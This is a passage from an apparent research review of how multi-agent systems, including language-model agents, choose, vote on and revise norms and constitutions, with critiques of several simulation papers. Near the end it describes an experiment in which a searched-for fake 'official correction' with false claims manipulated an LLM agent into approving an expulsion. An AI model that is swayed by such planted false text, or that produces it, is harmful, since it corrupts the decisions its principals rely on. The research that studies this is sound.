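With eight groups, one group's top choice was for the municipality to become the sustainable energy provider for the whole country, and another group ranked this last. With 45 groups, one was large and many contained only one person.

The paper reports that its method represents individuals substantially better than Lera-Leri and colleagues' single consensus. Much of this improvement comes simply from dividing people into smaller groups, because a smaller group of similar people can always find a position closer to its members, and a group of one fits perfectly. Deciding what to do with eight value systems is harder. The municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, but the hospital has only one corridor, so its robots all need to keep to the same side.

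### Majorities that go round in circles

The robots could skip the merging of values and vote on complete norm sets. Suppose they have three to choose from. A slow limit is the safest but makes deliveries late. Night deliveries are the most punctual but disturb patients' sleep. Quiet hours protect sleep but crowd all the traffic into the busiest part of the day. Three agents rank them by their own priorities:

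| Agent | Cares most about | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide company | Safety | Slow limit | Night deliveries | Quiet hours |
| Pharmacy | Punctuality | Night deliveries | Quiet hours | Slow limit |
| Ward | Quiet | Quiet hours | Slow limit | Night deliveries |

Two of the three agents prefer the slow limit to night deliveries, two prefer night deliveries to quiet hours, and two prefer quiet hours to the slow limit. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each agent's ranking is consistent. Whichever norm set is in force, two agents want to replace it with another, so a system that revised its norms by majority vote might never settle on one.

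The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the agents vote on two norm sets first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An agent that controls the order can get its first choice by saving it for last, provided the others vote sincerely.

This can backfire if the others think ahead. If the ward schedules the slow limit against night deliveries, with quiet hours last, the guide company can work out that the slow limit would lose the final vote to quiet hours, the company's last choice, so it votes for night deliveries in the first round. Night deliveries, the ward's worst outcome, then win both votes. The ward should have put the slow limit last. The guide company and the pharmacy would then have known that night deliveries would lose the final vote, and the pharmacy would have voted for quiet hours in the first round. Controlling the agenda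 is still an advantage, though a less obvious one.

Cycles need not be common. If three agents ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6% of the time. If the agents were voting only on a speed limit, and each preferred limits closer to its own ideal, there would be no cycle, because the middle agent's ideal would beat every other limit. Cycles become possible when norm sets differ in several ways at once, such as in their effects on several values.

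Other voting methods do not remove the difficulty. If each agent gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, all three norm sets get 3 points. Merging the agents' values before choosing norms can reproduce the cycle. If the three agents ranked three values in this circular pattern, Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula with p = 1 would produce a "consensus" that placed the first value above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, because the formula treats each pair separately. With p = ∞, it would place all three values level.

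A program can also design a policy to win votes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which people played a small economic game and voted on ways of redistributing the money. A program trained on simulated votes designed a policy that won a majority among new players. This method is useful for finding popular norms, but a policy that wins one vote may lose to an alternative that was not on the ballot.

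### Who can ask for a change

Before any vote, someone has to put a norm on the agenda. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, want ordinary agents to start the process. An agent could request a change on any of four grounds:

- Obeying the current norms leads to a conflict.
- Breaking a norm repeatedly turns out to be the rational choice.
- A new or revised norm could bring about a better outcome for the agent or the system.
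- The agent is dissatisfied with a norm, for example because it forbids an efficient way to reach a goal.

The agent sends its request to a synthesiser agent, which knows more about the domain and can see everything that the agents assigned to it do. The request describes the situation and the reason for the change, and includes a proposed norm if the agent can write one. The synthesisers turn requests into norms and must agree on each change. A final authority called the Oracle must then approve it.

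Morris-Martin and colleagues don't let ordinary agents write norms directly, because most would lack the necessary knowledge of the system and its history. Requiring this ability would also exclude simpler agents. Unlike Morales's observer, which waits for a conflict, the synthesisers can respond to an agent that notices a problem early. For example, a robot could report that its route is getting slower every week before a conflict occurs.

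The paper is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether synthesisers would handle requests fairly. They would have much of the power of an agenda-setter in a vote, because they word the proposals and can decline to put them forward. If the ward's synthesiser turned a request for quiet hours into a mild limit on night traffic, the other agents would never vote on quiet hours. The hospital could reduce this risk by publishing the original requests next to the resulting norms.

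### Deliberating every time or agreeing once

Requests, negotiations and votes all take time. *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024) asks whether agents could agree on rules once and then apply them automatically. In the simulation, groups of agents ride shared "megabikes" in search of boxes of energy. The riders must decide where to go, how hard to pedal, how to divide the energy and whom to admit or expel. They must also avoid a threat that can destroy the bike.

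Under deliberation, the riders discuss each decision as it arises. Under a social contract, they agree on rules that eliminate options until, ideally, only one remains. One of the paper's examples has two rules: a box must be within 100 units, and its payoff must be at least 1.5 times its distance. Suppose there are three boxes:

| Distance | Payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | Rejected, because the payoff is below 90 |
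| 40 | 70 | Accepted |
| 120 | 300 | Rejected, because the box is too far away |

The riders go to the second box without discussing it. If they had talked, they might have decided the third was worth the longer trip.

Contracts can require far fewer sessions than deliberation. The simulations had 100 iterations of 100 rounds each. If every round called for five decisions, deliberation could take up to 50,000 sessions, while one contract per iteration would take 100. This comparison does not measure the quality of the decisions.

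Scott and colleagues planned a simulation to compare contracts and deliberation directly, but left it for future work. They intended to measure riders' contentment by counting how many left their bikes or were thrown off, and expected contracts to produce at most about 10% more departures than deliberation. In their conclusion, they nevertheless write that the simulations show that contracts perform better.

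Their two simulations tested other questions. In one, sorting rules by the decision they apply to, so that agents check only the relevant ones, cut running time to about a fifth. The other compared a fixed rule with a changeable one. Under both, riders could initially consider only boxes within 1,000 units. In the changeable version, riders with less than half their maximum energy proposed extending the radius by 5% each turn, and the rest proposed shrinking it by 5%. With 2.5 boxes per agent, riders survived for about 80 rounds on average under the changeable rule and about 40 under the fixed one. With no boxes, both groups lasted about 20 rounds.

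This result supports letting agents revise a contract when conditions change. But the fixed rule failed because the riders used up the nearby boxes and could not look further away, so a larger fixed radius might have worked as well. The experiment also gave all riders the same aim, which made compromise easier than it would be between the pharmacy and the guide company.

### Misreported values

All these methods rely on agents' reports of their values, or on someone's estimate of those values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that people give ambiguous, biased or incomplete information, so a report can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive. Agents may also have a reason to lie, and how much they gain by lying depends on the method.

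In the example with five companies, the fifth company prefers punctuality, and its true answer is 0.1. If it answered 0, the egalitarian consensus would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, closer to the company's own view. The average would fall from 0.66 to 0.64, and the median would stay at 0.80. No company can pull the median closer to its own view by exaggerating, because the median changes only if an answer crosses to the other side of it. The egalitarian setting therefore protects the fifth company best but also gives it the most reason to exaggerate, and the company that answered 0.9 has the same reason to answer 1.

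Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method rewards a different exaggeration, which is overstating how much an agent cares about a value. To reflect how much agents care, the method makes a member's ratings count more in the group's compromise when the member puts a high weight on the value concerned. Their influence is proportional to 1 / (1 − weight)², so an agent that claims a weight of 0.9 has 25 times the influence of one that claims 0.5. Since an agent's weights must add up to 1, an agent that exaggerates one weight would lose influence on other values, and a claim that is too extreme could separate it from the group altogether.

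### Minorities and newcomers

Honest reports do not help a member that always loses. If the same three of the five companies agree on everything, they win every vote and the other two have no influence. Requiring unanimity would protect those two, but it would also let any company that likes the current norms block every revision. An exemption, such as the one that lets robots with blood samples exceed the speed limit, is a more limited protection. Exemptions work if the minority needs something that does little harm to the others. They would not help a ward that wants everybody to be silent at night.

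Members can also leave, but this protects them only if they have another group to join, as megabike riders do when they switch bikes. The pharmacy lacks this protection because it cannot deliver medicine through another hospital.

Newcomers raise the opposite problem, since they live under norms that others chose. Megabikes can admit riders after every round, but the riders negotiate a new contract only at the start of each iteration. A rider that joined in the third round could spend 97 rounds under a contract it didn't help negotiate, longer than riders survived on average even in the best conditions tested.

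If the group reopens its agreement for each newcomer, the method determines how much the newcomer can change the consensus. Before the company with urgent samples joined, the other four had a consensus of 0.80 for every value of p. After it joined, the consensus stayed at 0.80 with p = 1 but fell to 0.50 with p = ∞.

The median has a different weakness, because it depends on how many members hold each view. If the fifth company registered five robots as separate members, all answering 0.1, they would outnumber the other four companies and the median would fall from 0.80 to 0.10. The egalitarian consensus would stay at 0.50. The hospital could give each robot a fifth of a vote, but only if it knew that all five belonged to the same company. It would also need a rule on whether companies or robots count as members, which none of these methods provides, because each starts from a list of members.

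## Language-model agents that write and vote on their own rules

In most of the systems described so far, someone had to translate the norms into a notation that a program could process. Agents built on language models can read and write rules in ordinary language or in program code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls external tools. In this work, a constitution is a written set of rules that the harness inserts into the prompts.

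A constitution is easy to amend because the harness only has to insert different text. It has to insert the text at every call, though, because a model does not permanently learn what a prompt tells it, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. They also warn that natural language is ambiguous, a problem that the formal languages of earlier agents were meant to reduce. For example, "Be helpful" might mean carrying wood or telling a teammate where the wood is. Rules written as code are less ambiguous, and the system can execute them directly, but voters have to work out what the code will do.

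### Searching for a constitution from outside

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used automated search to look for a good constitution, and the agents had no say in it. Six agents, all running the same language model, live on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three of them collect wood for a shelter, and the other three collect stone and gems for a market. Each agent sees only the cells around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing or sending a message. It can also attack another agent, with a 25% chance of killing it, or try to steal. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so harming a rival is one way to survive.

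Kumar and colleagues rate each simulated society with a stability score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, and survival is the share of agents alive at the end. Conflict is the number of aggressive acts divided by 10, capped at 1. A negative total counts as 0.

The method is a genetic search like the one for tax codes, except that a language model writes the variations. The model receives a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes an improved version. Three populations of ten constitutions evolve side by side for up to 30 iterations and exchange their best members every five. The search started from rules that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. Kumar and colleagues compared the result with those starting rules, with three short principles ("be helpful",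 "be harmless", "be honest"), and with a constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Messages and gifts, share of actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by a model | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
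| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit anything they carry that their team needs. Others require agents to move towards whatever the team lacks most, and to broadcast only from a cell with at least two units of a needed resource. The last forbids attacks and theft except in response to an attack.

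A score of 0.556 is close to the maximum of 0.6. The Overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed one third, and the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6. Survival therefore contributes 0.1 to each of the last three scores in the table. The evolved constitution scores higher than the three principles entirely because of productivity, since neither society had any conflict.

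The score subtracted points for conflict, and the model that revised the constitutions received the conflict rate each time, although Kumar and colleagues write that the search had no explicit guidance towards cooperation. The evolved rule against aggression includes the reason "Minimizing conflict protects score." Kumar and colleagues checked that the evolved constitution still came out ahead under other weights, but they never set the weight for conflict to 0. That check also re-ranked finished constitutions, so it cannot show what a search without the penalty would have found.

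The comparison is also biased towards the evolved rules. Nobody tailored the three principles to this game. Claude supposedly knew the objective, but the published prompt explains the game without mentioning the score and says there is "no explicit winner". The search could also use the results of about 180 simulations, while Claude had no simulation results.

The figure of 0.556 is an average of ten runs, including two from the search that selected this constitution for scoring well in them. The resulting winner's curse is small. The search score was 0.577, so if those two runs averaged that, the other eight averaged about 0.551. However, the paper gives 0.570 as the highest of the ten runs, which is inconsistent with a search average of 0.577. Differences between searches matter more. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the lowest of these is hardly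 better than the score for the three principles.

The productivity figures do not fit the published rules of the game. The two projects need 300 units in total, and an agent gathers one unit per turn. With an elimination every ten turns, the agents have 180 turns in all, so they could gather at most 180 units, not the roughly 273 that 91% implies. The program must have used smaller projects or larger loads. The ranking of the four constitutions can still be right if they were all tested under the same rules.

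Kumar and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents did better by hardly communicating. They suggest that agents with the same precise rules can predict one another and don't need to talk. A simpler explanation is that every message uses a turn. For example, under the three principles, an agent that was already carrying wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it.

The constitution is a good set of work instructions for one game, but it is weak as a set of values. Its second rule requires each agent to keep its deposits above those of the teammate who has deposited least, which at least one agent must always fail to do. The score also omits a condition that Kumar and colleagues set for success, that both teams have a survivor, so it would not have penalised a constitution that raised productivity by sacrificing the market team.

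### Amending a constitution from inside

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares this kind of search with constitutions that the agents amend themselves. The agents start with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments, and all the agents vote on the proposals. An amendment passes if it gets more votes for than against, and the harness adds it to every agent's prompt. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate phase, so the agents voted without discussing the proposals.

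They used three games, each with six agents and an Overseer. One is a longer version of the grid world. In another, traders with private stocks and private goals exchange goods in pairs. The third is a public goods game, in which each player gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all six players contribute everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens. But a player gets back only a quarter of each token it puts in, so it always earns more by keeping its tokens. Players can also pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

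Each average comes from ten runs:

| Game | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The evolved constitutions clearly did best in the first two games. The agents' own amendments helped in the public goods game. Their average gain was larger in the grid world, but scores varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Neither method made a significant difference in trading. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps there, because whether a trade is good depends on what the other trader wants.

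The grid world results also cast doubt on the earlier explanation about messages. An agent there can send a message and do something else in the same turn, so sending fewer messages saves no time. With the same seven evolved rules as before, productivity was still 92%, compared with 62% without a constitution. Precise instructions therefore seem to help for other reasons as well.

But this version of the game lasts 80 turns, and the Overseer still eliminates an agent every ten turns, so all the agents are dead by turn 60 and survival was 0 in every run. In the best run under the evolved constitution, the agents completed both projects and scored 0.5, the maximum. It is hard to see what "stability" means if a society can get the maximum score by completing its projects before all its members die.

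The method Niranjani and colleagues used to produce the evolved constitutions also gave them an advantage. The model that wrote them had the exact formula for the score and could test each version in a simulation, whereas the agents that amended their own rules had a summary of how the society was doing and a few rounds of voting. The first method optimises the score directly, so the evolved rules' better score is unsurprising.

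### Penalties that nobody enforced

Niranjani and colleagues stress that none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules ever proposed costly punishment, in which an agent pays to penalise another. The evolved constitution for the public goods game does include it, in a rule that a player should spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less than 10. They conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that sanction their own members.

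This seems inconsistent with their own data. In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties, such as a 5% cut in the resource share of anyone who contributed too little. They did not assign one another the job of punishing, but wrote as though an authority would apply the penalties automatically. No such authority existed, because the simulation never carried out these rules, and the published prompts do not tell the agents this. The agents made the norm implementation problem described at the start of this report worse by assuming that enforcement was already in place.

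Many of the unenforced rules have more to do with values than anything the search produced. One public goods group voted to take 5% of the communal wealth each round and give it to the poorest quarter of players, but only if inequality was high, for instance if the Gini index exceeded 0.30. A grid world group guaranteed every member a minimum share and rewarded agents for mentoring those who had fallen behind. The simulation did not move any resources, so these rules could not reduce inequality. Reducing it would not have raised the score anyway, because the score measures only average wealth, not how equally the players share it. The experiment therefore does not show whether agents that write their own rules can promote fairness well.

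### When the game changes

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier in the public goods game and kept the evolved constitution as it was. At a multiplier of 1, the group neither gains nor loses by contributing. At 0.75, contributing destroys a quarter of every token, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The scores are hard to compare across rows, because they measure wealth against what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier. The figures in brackets convert them into average tokens per active player per round:

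| Multiplier | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (9.5) | 0.380 (11.3) | 0.470 (14.8) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (8.7) | 0.465 (9.7) | 0.475 (10.0) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (8.4) | 0.536 (8.8) | 0.477 (7.5) |

At a multiplier of 0.75, the evolved constitution goes from best to worst. It still requires every player to contribute 10 tokens, and the players obey, so each ends up with 7.5 tokens instead of the 10 they would have if they all ignored the rule. This illustrates the danger of fixing norms before the system runs. The problem is hard to see from the score alone, because the evolved constitution scores slightly higher at 0.75 than at 1.5.

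Niranjani and colleagues also conclude that the agents' own rules adapt to the incentives, but the evidence for this is weaker. At a multiplier of 1, contributions cannot change a group's total wealth, so every group should average 10 tokens. The groups without a constitution averaged only 8.7. Punishment is the only action that destroys wealth at this multiplier, so the agents were presumably punishing one another without a rule telling them to. The paper lists punishment as 0 in every run, but the published scores are slightly lower than they would be without punishment.

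If so, writing rules helped at this multiplier mainly by reducing punishment, whatever the rules said about contributions. The same could be true at 0.75, where groups with their own rules earned 8.8 tokens, well short of 10. Under the evolved constitution, players seem to have punished very little, because nearly everyone contributed in full. Testing that constitution without its punishment rule would show whether the threat of punishment mattered or whether "contribute 10" was enough.

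Niranjani and colleagues propose combining the methods, so that a search supplies the first constitution and the agents amend it as conditions change. They have not tested this. The combination would still have the enforcement problem unless the system could carry out what the agents enacted.

### Laws that the system executes

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes agents that write laws as Python programs, which the simulation runs. The environment, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends an existing fishing simulation. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs 7 fish per round and starves if its catch and savings together fall short.

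After fishing, the agents discuss the situation and may each propose a law. A law can cap catches, collect and distribute fish through a common treasury, or expel members. Each law is a program, which a sandbox runs on a copy of the current state. If the program breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating fish from nothing, the agent that proposed it sees the error and can revise the law twice. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

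Rehm tested eight language models, with five runs for each model in each condition. A run counts as a success if the group lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves:

| Lake | Capacity | Sustainable catch (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample fish | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

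With ample fish, self-government raised the number of successes from 21 to 30 out of 40. The probability of a difference this large by chance is 3.5% for this comparison alone, but 21.1% after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Laws may help when there is enough fish and the group only needs restraint, but this result does not establish that.

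Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed four agents and there are five. Rehm tried three changes to the way the agents govern themselves:

| Under fatal scarcity | Success | Average members left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Majority vote, with 100 fish in the treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

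(The averages count runs that ended early as having no members left.)

The last two rows have the same success rate for very different reasons. The lake falls short by 7 fish per round, so a treasury of 100 fish can cover the gap for the whole game if the agents pass a law to distribute them. All five members survived in ten of the eleven successes with a treasury, whereas all eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members. Both outcomes count as "intact" survival under Rehm's measure, because only starvation counts as a failure.

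A group can therefore succeed by expelling far more members than it needs to. In the 15 runs with extended reasoning that lasted 12 rounds, about two members remained on average. The only success under ordinary majority vote came from a law that expelled four of the five members. Most people would not call that preserving a community, but it receives the maximum score under the formula. Rehm reports the number of survivors separately, which reveals the problem.

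### Why the laws failed to pass

The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes under ordinary majority vote, and enacted 531. Laws that capped catches passed 35% of the time, and welfare laws 23%. Laws whose preview named someone for expulsion made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these expulsion laws passed. Rehm concludes that the obstacle to expulsion is the vote, since the agents were able to write laws that removed members.

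The voters may have been partly right to resist expulsions. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone would have expelled at least two members at once, although expelling one is enough when the lake is healthy. A group that had already overfished might have needed to expel more, but rejecting such a law is not obviously a mistake. When one agent could enact laws alone, every proposed expulsion took effect, and 85% of the runs still failed. That agent also passed fewer laws of all kinds, so the result does not isolate the effect of voting.

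Self-interest clearly influenced the votes. Nearly all the expulsion laws set out a criterion, such as a member's resources or position in a list, and the agents that wrote them learned whom they would remove when the sandbox ran the program and previewed the result. In the ordinary and treasury conditions, agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when the preview named only others, and 19% of the time when it named them. But agents that a law would have spared seldom supported it either. Under ordinary majority vote with fatal scarcity, they voted yes 18% of the time, and the named agents did so 6% of the time.

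The programs did not always match their descriptions. The law that expelled four members was described as a fair lottery, but its code made no random choice and sorted the agents by length of membership. Because they had all joined at the same time, their order in the list presumably decided who stayed.

The sandbox could not catch errors of this kind, and it tested a law only in the current state. One welfare law gave fish to poor agents without deducting the fish from the treasury. It passed the test because nobody was poor at the time. Later, whenever an agent needed help, the simulation cancelled the payment because it created fish from nothing. A model checker of the kind described earlier would also examine future states, if the model were small enough.

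### What voters see on the ballot

Some expulsion laws take effect only if the fish stock falls below a certain level. If the stock is above that level when the sandbox runs the law, the preview shows nobody leaving. Such laws passed more often during the games, but that might be because they were better laws. Rehm therefore took one from the records and put two versions of it to a vote. The law caps catches when stock is low and expels any agent that cannot meet its needs. In one version, the threshold was just above the current stock, so the law would expel an agent at once and the preview showed which one. In the other, the threshold was 10 fish and the preview showed no expulsions. Voters passed the first version 8% of the time and the second 55%.

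Rehm describes the immediate and deferred expulsion laws as the same law, but a law that will expel someone today is worse for the victim than one that might do so later or never. In the games, groups went on to expel someone after enacting 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim, compared with 24 of the 66 deferred laws. A voter who wanted to keep everyone in the group but also wanted a plan for emergencies could reasonably reject the immediate version and accept the deferred one.

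A follow-up experiment separated the timing from the name. To hide the name in the immediate version, the preview stated only that one agent would leave:

| Expulsion | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15% | 9% |
| Only if stock falls to 10 | 55% | 33% |

Each row shows the same law with different ballots. Naming the victim lowered approval by 6 points in one case and 22 in the other, so most of the original gap came from timing. The drop came almost entirely from agents who were themselves named. For the deferred law, approval fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it named another agent. A careful reader of the ballot could have identified the victim without the name, because the ballot also showed which agent was short of fish.

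Most voters noticed the expulsion. Two thirds of those who saw a one-sentence summary of the deferred law mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, as did 80% of those who saw the full code. But the law passed 74% of the time with the summary and only 35% of the time with the code. The pass rate for a harmless version, which raised the poor agent's catch limit instead of expelling it, also fell, from 81% with the summary to 45% with the code. Perhaps the agents were more cautious about code they had to interpret. A change in presentation that has nothing to do with anyone's values could therefore decide whether a law passes.

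### Notes that change a vote

In a further experiment, Rehm had agents vote on a simpler law that expelled one named agent, and sometimes added a note at the start of the prompt. Without a note, agents accepted their own expulsion 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% under fatal scarcity, when it would save the other four. Agents also took procedure seriously. A note that expulsion required a proven violation and a prior warning, neither of which the law provided, cut approval of expelling another agent from 50% to 23%. A note that the expelled agent would not survive for long cut it only to 40%.

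Other notes specified what agents should care about. Under fatal scarcity, 91% of voters accepted their own expulsion after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest. Each note is a short paragraph, although Rehm attributes the difference to a single sentence. The duty note also endorses expulsion and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded". Rehm concedes in an appendix that its effect is an upper bound on what framing can do. In every condition, more than 90% of voters reported an ethical concern, so the notes changed how agents acted on their concerns more than whether they had them.

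Rehm infers that the agents have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice. This need not count against using them for self-governance, because a constitution is also text in the prompt, and it would be useless if agents ignored text that told them what to value. But it means that an agent's vote reflects the values of whoever wrote the prompt at least as much as any of its own. If the pharmacy's robot voted on the hospital's speed limit, a line about patient safety at the top of the ballot might outweigh the priorities its owner had given it.

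False information can have the same effect. In an exploratory test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a program searched for a message that would make the agent approve an expulsion when fish were plentiful. Ordinary peer pressure did not work reliably. The most effective message was written as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake could not feed everyone, that the victim had agreed to leave, and that it would receive support afterwards. This message raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37 in 40. If true, these claims would have been good reasons to vote yes, so a deceived agent's vote can look principled.

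## Which decisions people still make

In Rehm's experiment, a person wrote the notes that changed how the language-model agents voted. People also chose the size of the lake, the 7 fish each agent needed and the majority rule. All self-governing systems start from inputs like these. The agents that Niranjani and colleagues studied wrote their own amendments, but the researchers fixed the majority vote, the ten turns between votes and the scoring formula.

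### What designers supply

Nine inputs recur in methods for finding, judging and revising norms. Programs can take over part of the work for many of them, but this brings in new assumptions:

| Input | How a program can take over part of the choice | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Designers usually list them, but language-model agents can describe a situation in their own words | The prompt shows the agents everything that matters |
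| Possible norms | Morales's observer derives norms from conflicts, and language models write them freely | The designer has defined conflicts well, or the system can carry out whatever the agents write |
| Value functions | Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plan to fit formulas to the judgements of medical staff | The chosen criteria cover the value, and the staff broadly agree |
| Weights among values | Lera-Leri and colleagues merge members' stated preferences, and other programs infer weights from choices | The setting of p is fair, or choices reveal values |
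| Baseline | Montes and Sierra set it by hand, but a program could use the norms in force | The current norms are a fair starting point |
| Agents' behaviour | Game solvers predict it, and language models imitate it | Agents are rational, or models react as the real agents would |
| Trigger for revision | Dell'Anna and colleagues' program acts when the system is too likely to miss its objectives | The objectives and the threshold still reflect the values |
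| Voting rule | Agents can vote on a replacement | The current rule is a fair way to choose the next one |
| Limits on change | Agents can amend them under a higher-level rule | Somebody has set the higher-level rule well |

Automating one decision usually leaves people with another to make. If a program infers weights from behaviour, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes, someone has to decide whose behaviour counts and what alternatives those people had. For example, if the robots have always made deliveries at night because the lifts were full all day, a program might wrongly infer that the hospital gives little weight to patients' sleep.

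The state variables limit all later choices. If the hospital's system does not record noise, no value function can include it, and a program that learns weights cannot learn how much quiet matters.

### What agents may attempt and what takes effect

Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, explain how agents can be autonomous in a system that people have designed. Agents decide for themselves whether to enter or leave the system and what to attempt inside it, but an action takes effect only if it complies with the system's constraints. For example, a delivery robot can request the lift at any time, but the lift comes only if the rules allow it.

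Designers can build values into the agents' decision-making or into the governance of the whole system. Noriega and Plaza illustrate this with a city's water policy. The city chooses sustainability as a value and interprets it as a target for average water use per person. It then chooses the means, such as subsidies for water-saving devices or standards for new housing. A household that doesn't care about sustainability might still install a device to get the subsidy.

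A simulation can compare policies on three measures. Effectiveness is how far a policy meets its goals, adequacy takes its costs into account, and acceptability combines the two from one stakeholder's point of view. People still choose the values, interpret them and decide how to assess the results.

The account fits a lift-booking system better than a corridor. In a corridor, a robot can exceed the speed limit unless the hospital has capped its motor. Noriega and Plaza also assume that observable features of the world show whether the values are satisfied. They leave to future research how the means of promoting a value should evolve. If agents could change the constraints, they could vote to make more of their own attempts succeed, so the system would also need rules about which changes to the constraints take effect.

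### The regress of standards

Changing a value function raises a similar problem. Suppose the hospital's safety score falls each time a robot comes within 50 centimetres of a person, and the robots propose reducing that distance to 20 centimetres. A program that selects whichever formula gives the higher score will select the laxer one, because fewer events count against safety.

If the program instead used the old formula to judge the norms that each formula leads to, the new formula could at best tie, even if it were better. This is because a search that works properly with the old formula will already have found the norms that score highest on it. A third standard, such as the number of complaints, could decide between the formulas, but it might need revision too, and the program would then need a fourth standard to judge that revision.

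Agents that modify themselves face this problem in practice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a model in which an agent scores possible changes with its current evaluator. If that evaluator omits a relevant constraint, the agent may keep a change that is unsafe in new conditions. *SEABench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, checks for drift caused by optimising for success at the current task, without any attacker.

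A voting rule that can be used to replace itself has the same difficulty. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, calls a rule self-maintaining if no vote taken under it would replace it. Voters prefer the rule under which they expect to get their way more often.

Suppose the hospital's five companies decide by majority, and on any future question each is equally likely to want a yes or a no, independently of the others. A company gets its way if at least two of the other four agree with it, which happens 69% of the time. If three companies exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves, each of the three gets its way 75% of the time, and each excluded company 50% of the time. The three have enough votes to pass this change on their own.

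Gafni proves that with such evenly split, independent preferences, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining if indifferent voters may support a change. A dictator always gets its way, so it has no reason to accept another rule. The proof covers rules under which a unanimous vote always decides and extra support never defeats a motion. The basic model also assumes that voters do not look ahead. If they did, each of the three companies might reject the plan for fear that the other two would exclude it next. Gafni analyses such voters separately.

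Gafni summarises earlier work by Barberà and Jackson, which found that simple majority was the only stable rule among those that treat all voters alike. A designer can therefore protect majority rule by banning unequal votes, as long as the agents cannot vote to lift the ban.

### Farms that rewrote their promises

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studied agents that revise their own constitutions under competitive pressure. In the simulation, 50 barley farms and 50 hops farms each follow a written constitution, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes their decisions. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

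- Each farm plants one of two seeds on offer. Five kinds of seed yield between 1 and 5 units, depending on the farm, and a sixth kind is rotten and yields nothing.
- The program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. The two see each other's constitution, and they make beer only if both agree to trade.
- Each farm decides what share of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
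- Each farm revises its constitution.

The program then replaces 40 of the 100 farms. Each new farm inherits the constitution of an earlier farm, and the more a farm has invested, the more likely the program is to choose it.

In each revision, the model has a 25% chance of rewriting one randomly selected principle from scratch, using only the farm's results from the latest round. It then edits the whole constitution, with instructions to preserve existing information and add new observations. A constitution can hold ten principles of up to 50 words each. It is the farm's only memory, so promises to humans and notes about seeds have to share that space.

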